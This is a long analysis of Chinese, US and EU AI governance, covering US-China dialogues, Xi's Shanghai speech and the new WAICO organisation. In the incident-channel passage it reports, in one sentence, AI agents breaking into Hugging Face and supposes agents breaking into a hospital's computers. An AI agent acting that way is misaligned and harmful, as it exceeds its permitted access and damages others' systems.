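Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" in federal court, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported in August. The judge refused to block the ban, finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI also failed to get an injunction against California's law on disclosing training data, and that case is on appeal,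 according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In China, a company could not expect to sue over a national AI rule, nor could a province expect to win against the central government.

The state's role in investment also differs, but only in degree. *China's AI Policies* (2026) describes the American industry as more concentrated than China's, where the government actively coordinates a wider spread of companies and institutions. America's largest technology companies can pay for enormous data centres themselves. The EU announced a €200 billion AI investment programme in 2025, but expected most of the money to come from private investors.

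The market-driven approach doesn't necessarily produce better companies. Chinese developers became competitive while their government was adding regulatory hurdles. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this partly to capital, research talent and computing power, which it considers far more important than regulation. By this account, Bradford's labels can describe how governments treat AI companies without explaining which companies succeed.

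### Where the labels mislead

"Market-driven" poorly describes several recent American policies. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It also decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. If the Senate negotiators succeed, officials in Washington could stop a release much as the CAC can, though presumably over weapons and cyber attacks rather than politics.

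American policy does place some political requirements on language models. Under an executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A company that does not meet these requirements can still sell its model to other customers, unlike a company that fails the Chinese filing tests.

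The EU's delay weakens the case for calling its approach "rights-driven". A job applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 will have fewer rights than the EU originally promised. Lawmakers insisted that the Omnibus would not reduce the level of protection, which may be true of the rules themselves. DeHavilland argues that the EU's appeal will depend on whether it can turn its regulatory identity into an industrial advantage, and the delay suggests that European governments share this concern. Singer and Sheehan's theory that China loosens controls when it feels weak would also fit Europe fairly well.

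People in China can also enforce some rights against companies, though enforcing them against the police or the CAC would be much harder. A Hangzhou company told a quality-control supervisor that AI could now do much of the job, offered lower-paid work and dismissed the supervisor for refusing it. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* In a similar case in Beijing, an arbitration commission ruled that adopting AI was the company's choice, not an unforeseeable shock. Most American employees would have no such claim, because their employers can generally dismiss them for any reason that isn't specifically illegal.

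Another contributor to ChinaFile suggests that much of the difference comes from habit. China already had many internet rules for controlling information and the market, and wrote its AI rules in the same way. The United States had left the internet mostly to companies, lawsuits and existing agencies, and did the same with AI. This explains the form of the rules better than Bradford's labels do, but it cannot explain the recent change in US policy.

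The three governments have fairly similar policies on open-weight models. China promotes them, the American Action Plan encourages them, and the EU exempts most of them from some paperwork. Their motives differ, since American officials partly want an alternative to the Chinese models already popular abroad. None of the three has a good answer for what should happen when someone removes a model's safeguards.

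The labelling rules in China and the European Union are even more alike. Like China, the EU requires visible labels on some AI content and marks that software can read, though it exempts publishers from labelling AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). California has passed its own law on hidden marks for images, video and audio.

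The rules on AI companions for children have the same aims in China and California, but China's are stricter. China bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner, while California allows it if companies keep the conversation free of sexually explicit material and remind the child at least every three hours that the companion is not human. Both require companies to respond when a user talks about suicide. California also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, without waiting for a regulator to act.

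## How China and Western governments describe each other's AI governance

Chinese and Western AI rules have more in common than one would guess from how their officials describe each other. The fullest recent statement of the Chinese view is Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), mentions the United States only once, as the place where scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years ago, but criticism of American policy is easy to find in it.

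### The four points of Xi's speech

Xi's first point was that countries should encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the conference and called it the world's largest open-source model. Xi's point implies a contrast with the leading American developers, who keep their best models closed. The contrast fits those companies better than it fits the American government, whose AI Action Plan also encourages open-weight models. Three months after the conference, Chinese ministries proposed limits on AI exports.

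Xi's second point was that AI should be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He repeated the formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response from the Politburo session of April 2025. Few governments would object to that, but Xi then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Overstretching here means calling ordinary trade or research a security matter in order to restrict it. Chinese officials mainly have in mind the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Because both requests are in the same point, a government that endorses human control of AI may also seem to endorse China's complaint about chips.

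American officials reply that advanced chips have military uses, so the complaint can only be judged chip by chip, and the speech includes no such assessment. China is also not well placed to make the complaint, because Xi's own "holistic" concept of national security, announced in 2014, started with 11 fields, including culture and ecology.

Xi's third point was the diversity of civilisations. He said that AI should not undermine "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. "Humanity's common values" is a set phrase, which Xi used at the United Nations in 2015 for peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Party officials prefer it to "universal values", which they regard as Western. Xi implied that American models spread American values, which the research on state media and training data makes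 plausible. However, he referred to the cultures of countries, and the speech offers nothing to minorities whose culture differs from their government's.

Last, on global governance, Xi asked for "true multilateralism" and a "consensus-based" framework, and said that countries should recognise the UN's "important role". "True" implies that some multilateralism is false, presumably that of the G7 and other groups China does not belong to. *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine China Today, calls the UN's role "central" rather than "important". Xi's weaker wording leaves more room for other bodies, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had helped found in Shanghai the day before.

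Xi also promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. That is about 1,000 training places each year, or perhaps eight for each developing country.

### Soloists and symphonies

The most quoted line of the speech was that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not a "solo performance by a single country", a clear reference to the United States. "Solo performance" is out of date as a description of the industry, partly because Chinese models are now second only to American ones.

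At the same conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the supply of chips and limits on exchanges of talent. His warning about monopoly could apply to Alibaba as well as to OpenAI. Xi's warning a year later was about a single country and did not mention companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke at the 2026 conference, was closer to Li when he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. His statement is awkward for China too, since it is one of those few countries.

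### American dominance and European rights

At a UN Security Council session in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called at the same session for a global consensus and urged major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, according to AI Safety in China.

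Kratsios rejected central control, which is more than China had asked for. A framework that needs consensus cannot bind the United States against its will, and China's government, which insists on sovereignty, would not want central control either. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts fear that even joint safety tests could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and would probably consider any deep inspection of a model's weights and code unacceptable. Kratsios's objection makes more sense as a worry that advisory texts can later become requirements, as they have within China.

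The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

European officials use a different vocabulary. The first article of the EU's AI Act sets out the aims of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Xi similarly called in Shanghai for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity", but his speech does not contain the word "rights", whereas the European law gives people a right to complain to an authority when AI fails them.

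In its 2019 strategy paper on China, the EU called the country, among other things, "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". Yet at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the EU and China both signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. "The West" is therefore a loose term here, and Chinese diplomats have good reason to treat Brussels and Washington separately.

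### Three claims worth checking

Nobody can test a metaphor such as AI as a symphony, and claims about "dominance" or "trustworthy" AI are almost as hard to test. But China and Western governments also make factual claims about each other.

China's charge of exclusion is largely true of chips and supply chains. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy, and only under licence. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The US-led Pax Silica partnership on AI supply chains includes Japan, Britain and India but not China. When the United States signed a supply-chain agreement with nine countries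 that November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological dividing lines and "closed and exclusive small circles".

The record on safety is more mixed. Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and China signed the resulting declaration. A year later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Some of the separation is also China's choice. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own supply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in 2026 the US government used its export rules to bar all foreign nationals, not only Chinese ones, from one of Anthropic's models.

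The Western charge that China promotes authoritarian rules is sound if it means that Chinese proposals would protect governments that censor their chatbots. Xi's speech left values to each country, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to disrupt another country's social order. A government could easily apply that to a foreign chatbot that gives an honest account of a protest. However, nothing in Xi's speech would require other countries to censor their chatbots.

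The evidence outside the speeches is stronger. The Financial Times reported in 2019, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, so the Action Plan's accusation has some basis. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls China the top exporter of surveillance equipment and other tools of repression. A police force that buys Chinese cameras probably gains more from them than from any declaration. But selling cameras is different from proposing rules, and some of the buyers are democracies.

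Bessent made the third claim on 8 September 2026, when many people in the AI industry were calling for slower development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering", which supports his claim. But the claim has not been properly tested, because Washington never publicly offered to slow down if Beijing did the same.

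In the unofficial meetings that Geopolitechs describes, some Chinese experts made an argument that mirrors Bessent's: if Americans were really worried about advanced AI, they should strengthen their own rules before asking anything of China. Chinese state television made this a condition for talks around the start of September, asking whether Washington shouldn't first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits. The think tank replies in its report that much of this is already under way, because state attorneys general have been investigating OpenAI and Illinois has passed its audit law. It adds that Washington restricts American models more than Chinese open-weight ones, which few people on either side seem to have noticed.

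### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials describe AI governance in different terms, so they have to find shared wording whenever they announce a result. They have tended to agree on a sentence or two and add the rest separately.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | American account only | Chinese account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to American restrictions on China's AI sector |
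| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI would follow | The aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A formal announcement of an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
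| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in more cooperation | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments on AI. White House and State Department technology officials led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had too many diplomats and did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. The Chinese side spent much of its time on American restrictions. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 ended the talks.

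Joe Biden and Xi had more success in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, as of mid-2026. They probably succeeded because the statement was too narrow to require either president to accept the other's idea of safety, and neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. Both countries can still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would rather bring in Britain, France and Russia and work out more detailed controls.

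Official talks then stopped until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington in April 2026. Geopolitechs suggests that the alarm led to diplomacy partly because terrorists and criminals could use Chinese models if American developers had to hold back their most dangerous models while Chinese developers released similar ones.

At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May. Washington published no parallel statement, according to Asia Society, although Bessent listed the talks among the summit's top three achievements. He expected them to begin within eight weeks, but they took four months to start. Asia Times (2026) reported that, in the meantime, Chinese state media said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

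Bessent presented a proposal for an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also set aside China's main grievance. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Trade officials at least have access to their leaders, but Asia Society worries most that neither government has an agency with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

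Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by" November, while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in" November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, not just systems that surpass humans. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese announcement.

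The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, had warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. An American official could quickly call Beijing to say that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the American official would have to know about it and be willing to admit it, and the Chinese official would have to believe the explanation. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

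The Center for American Progress had recommended five results before the summit, and the two governments delivered two of them, the hotline and a date for another meeting. They did not define a "genuine security threat" from AI, promise to publish research on keeping AI under control or issue a joint presidential statement about it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

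### Shenzhen and the military question

On 10 November, Bessent said the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

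Bessent announced the main AI result on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These commitments differ, because a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second.

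In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, which is close to the Shanghai speech. The article also attributes the term "super intelligence" to Trump. It does not mention military decisions, the testing of models or the round of the AI dialogue due that month.

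In 2024 both governments put the sentence about nuclear weapons in their own accounts, so its absence this time is a reason to treat the military agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation, although Chinese officials may have published less than the presidents discussed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a common text. They would still have to define "involved", since the word also covers an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes.

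## How China promotes its approach through the UN and a new international organisation

China can't settle its disputes over chips or military AI without the United States, but it can promote its way of governing AI to other countries. Between 2023 and 2026, it moved from issuing a statement of principles to setting up an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

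| Step | What it asks for | Who backed it | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Respect for national sovereignty; equal weight for development and security | China | Nothing |
| UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Help for developing countries in building AI skills and infrastructure | The Assembly, by consensus | Nothing; it is a recommendation |
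| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Cooperation on 13 points, including safety, computing and data standards | The World AI Conference in Shanghai, which published it | Nothing |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Joint work on AI skills, standards and technology | 29 countries at first, 37 by the end of the month | Membership duties, such as annual contributions, for countries that ratify |

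### Three years of proposals

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Its pairing of development and security comes almost unchanged from domestic planning documents. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, writes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that two of the Initiative's principles laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for sovereignty, and AI as a "global public good" under the UN. Two years after the announcement, China (2025) submitted the Initiative's text to a UN panel on science and technology as its contribution on AI.

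The 2024 resolution was the first of these steps that needed other governments' approval. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus, and the United States supported it, as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. The resolution supports training, which few governments would vote against, and it gave a UN mandate to work that China wanted to do anyway. China has since held several workshops to carry it out, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation. China also co-chairs, with Zambia, a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, counts eighty countries and UN entities in the group and notes that the resolution also connects AI with national sovereignty.

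The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. At the conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation outside the UN. The plan's opening paragraph refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", the phrase Xi had introduced to the Politburo three months earlier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the plan's safety proposals detailed but unclear about implementation.

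Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and governments signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's proposal, which is fast for a treaty. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and nearly two years later fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. But governments that ratify the European convention accept duties towards their own citizens, while WAICO members mainly have to pay their share.

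### China and the UN's own AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states. China supports both but does not lead either. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

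According to the panel's first report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. All other countries shared the remaining 10% or so, which puts China on the rich side of the divide it promises to close. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought they would politicise the evidence.

Before the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, which help explain why China's message is well received. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China addresses its offers to governments. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva to talk about adoption and growth, a message fairly similar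 to China's, except that China also offers training places.

CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, also launched an initiative in Geneva that week to pool tools for evaluating AI models.

The Assembly has given the panel three years but has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. WAICO will have a permanent headquarters whatever the Assembly decides. Basu expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. The 37 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, a useful bloc but far short of a majority.

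### What the founding agreement says

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI.

WAICO is meant to match members' needs with what other members supply, so a country that wanted software to detect crop disease could use it to find a Chinese or Brazilian supplier. It is also meant to train people, support open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

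The organisation has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its own chair and may admit observers and set up working groups.

The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. The numbers below assume that every member present votes.

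| Members | Attendance needed | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed at full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the fewest with which WAICO can start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29, all founders | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37, all signatories | 25 | 17 | 25 |

(Magliveras says that 13 votes would do among 29 members and a single vote among three. Two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14, though, and one vote could decide a meeting of two only if the other member abstained.)

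Under these rules, a proposal could pass with the support of fewer than half the members, and China has no veto. China's influence will come from hosting the headquarters, from having most of the technology that other members want, and perhaps from paying a large part of the budget.

Members' contributions will be based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider members' level of development. WAICO may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its purposes, and it may earn revenue from projects. With the Council's approval, a company such as Huawei could help fund a body that coordinates technical standards for products it sells.

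The agreement leaves WAICO outside the UN system, although it is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote "convergence" with UN work on AI. This differs from China's original suggestion in the 2023 Initiative, which supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

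Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day adopt binding principles. Its functions give it little basis for doing so, because it aligns and coordinates rules but can't impose them on a member that disagrees. Members can also leave with a year's notice.

### Who signed, and what is still missing

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Later signatories, 30 and 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
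| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list comes from SESEC's annex and matches the official count of 29 founders, plus eight later countries. SESEC counts all 37 as members, but those eight only signed the agreement, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The founders had also only signed it. The agreement enters into force after three countries ratify it, and would then bind only those that had ratified.

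Ten of the 29 founders are African countries, though participants in a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise had the early impression that few had taken part. None of the founders is Western or strongly Western-aligned, as India's World notes, although Serbia is formally a candidate to join the EU. Georgia, which signed later, is also a candidate.

India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not join the new organisation, although all three belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference in Shanghai, but Thailand did not sign.

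China wants WAICO fully operating as soon as possible, according to CRI's *Cina* (2026), an Italian-language report from the state broadcaster. After the second round of signatures the organisation was still settling its leadership, and on 24 August Magliveras described its entry into force as a future event. The Council still has to meet, write its rules of procedure, define the chair's powers and agree on a scale of contributions, which signatories have not yet been asked to pay.

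### Domestic habits abroad

Three Chinese agencies released international documents at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, each in its usual area of interest. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) published a plan for economic cooperation, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) proposed common standards for AI agents, and the industry ministry guided a plan on ethics.

The NDRC's plan has eight initiatives, which Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists as data, computing power, open source, putting AI to use, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for good. Five of them, all listed before safety, are about spreading AI. The plan also extends the domestic AI Plus programme to other countries, with cooperation in manufacturing, healthcare, education and farming. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global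 South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan never names WAICO but is "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) has the same order of priorities. Its first point is company-led innovation, and its second is the use of AI in industries and households, including a new "token economy".

The international AI agreements and plans that China backs also give countries discretion over how they act. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ethics plan calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions". An AI declaration by leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, makes cooperation on AI applications voluntary, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads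 of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Chinese provinces have similar room to adapt national plans, but Beijing decides on their officials' promotions and has no such power over foreign governments.

Of China's international efforts, the CAC's proposal on agents is the most likely to shape technical standards. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) describes a call for shared technical standards, interoperable infrastructure and cooperation on data across borders. If a traveller in Jakarta asks an agent to book a hotel in Shanghai, the hotel's own agent must be able to check whom the traveller's agent represents and how much it may spend, so the two need a common protocol. If that protocol is Chinese, Chinese companies will have a head start and foreign companies will have to adapt. China is also writing domestic standards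 for agents, which gives its regulators a ready-made draft for international ones. Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought that China and the United States might have separate standards.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi offered the 5,000 training places and the MAZU weather-warning system. Caixin Global reports that China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Some of this predates WAICO. A centre for BRICS countries opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and there is another for Laos.

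The centres resemble the national pilot bases that Chinese cities compete for, and competition to host them has already begun. The day after the signing, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia.

China's filing system has not travelled in the same way. None of the NDRC's eight initiatives is about screening chatbots before launch.

### Would members depend on Chinese technology?

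Chinese companies, especially Huawei, already hold important positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Basu argues that this gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use the technology, and expects more training and equipment to increase that leverage.

Some Chinese scholars share a version of this worry. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai warns that buying equipment, platform access or short courses can leave a country dependent. The team would rather see local computing power, models for neglected languages and the ability to test models for safety.

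The same report presents Malaysia as a success, calling it the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack" AI system. In this system, the company Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese AI chips, and Malaysia keeps control of its data. But the system depends on imported chips, so it is not sovereign by the standard of self-reliance that China applies to itself.

The best reply is that open models reduce this dependence. If Malaysia fell out with China, Skyvast could keep running the models it had already downloaded, though it would struggle to replace its chips. A customer that uses a closed American model over the internet can lose access overnight, as Washington's ban on foreign users of one Anthropic model showed. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of the American-led Pax Silica partnership now want reassurance that they will keep access to American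 models. Guterres praised China's open models and called open source essential for making AI accessible.

Price matters too, because a ministry in Lusaka or Phnom Penh may not need the world's best model. But cheap models are only useful while someone keeps making them. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak think tank, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that companies cannot charge much for models that anyone can download, and that fierce competition in China squeezes their margins further. The companies Beijing is relying on to achieve its ambitions may run short of money. Members would keep the old models, but the next ones could be closed or expensive.

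MAZU, a weather-warning system named after a Chinese sea goddess, illustrates the difference between help and dependence. A weather service gains a lasting benefit if its own staff can run the system, correct its errors and feed it local data. If it only receives warnings from a server in China, they are still useful, but it depends on China to keep supplying them.

### What members want for themselves

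Governments' statements suggest that they joined for the benefits rather than to take sides. Kazakhstan is the clearest example. Tokayev proposed a "digital bridge" with China and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. Three weeks before signing the WAICO agreement, Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica. It now takes part in both camps' technology programmes, and few of the benefits require it to choose between them.

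Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online scams and human trafficking. He welcomed China into a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on these crimes, so Thailand may get that help without joining WAICO.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI. His government plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years. Brazil and Kenya attended the G7 summit in France as partner countries in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

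Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institution, but dozens of them have since signed up. Basu also argued that these countries use Chinese products selectively, deal with several powers at once, and see value in human-rights safeguards, and those claims hold up better.

Large developing countries can decline to join the new organisation, as India has. It is building its own models and collecting data in more than 22 Indian languages. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* treats India's decision as a sign of the strategic choices that countries now face. India does, however, belong to another great power's project, Pax Silica.

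### Censorship and copied rules

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, makes the human-rights case against WAICO. Caster argues that when China promotes "cyber sovereignty", it asks other governments to defer to state control of information. On this view, WAICO can gradually make Chinese practice look normal by training officials, convening governments and setting standards, without replacing any existing body. Its members can then promote that practice in more influential forums.

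This is plausible even though the programme is small. A poor country may have only a handful of officials who write its AI rules, so a few training places could reach most of them. The purposes in WAICO's agreement include "ethical and trustworthy" AI, but Magliveras's list of them does not mention human rights, so the Council would be unlikely to act against a member that censors its chatbots.

Members' legislation so far gives Caster's argument less support. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 and Vietnam's of December 2025 both sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. The Kazakh and Vietnamese laws also require labels on AI-generated content, an idea that could have come from the EU, China or neither. It is much harder to find a country that has copied China's filing system or its 31 risks.

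Governments also censor the internet without Chinese instruction. Basu notes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, use shutdowns or content blocking much as Iran and Russia do, mainly for domestic reasons. India is not a member of WAICO.

Censorship can spread more directly through the software itself. An official in Dakar who asks a Chinese model about a protest in China may get a poor answer even if Senegal has not changed any law. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. This would happen without WAICO too, since anyone can download the models, but a platform that matches members with suppliers could speed it up. Members could test models in their own languages before buying, and Yao's team recommends that they have the tools to do so.

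### A rival to existing bodies, with little on safety

In July 2025 the BRICS leaders declared that the world should avoid fragmented and duplicated AI governance and keep the UN at the centre. Later that month China proposed WAICO. Seven of the ten BRICS members have now signed its agreement, so they will have to explain how a separate organisation avoids the duplication they warned against.

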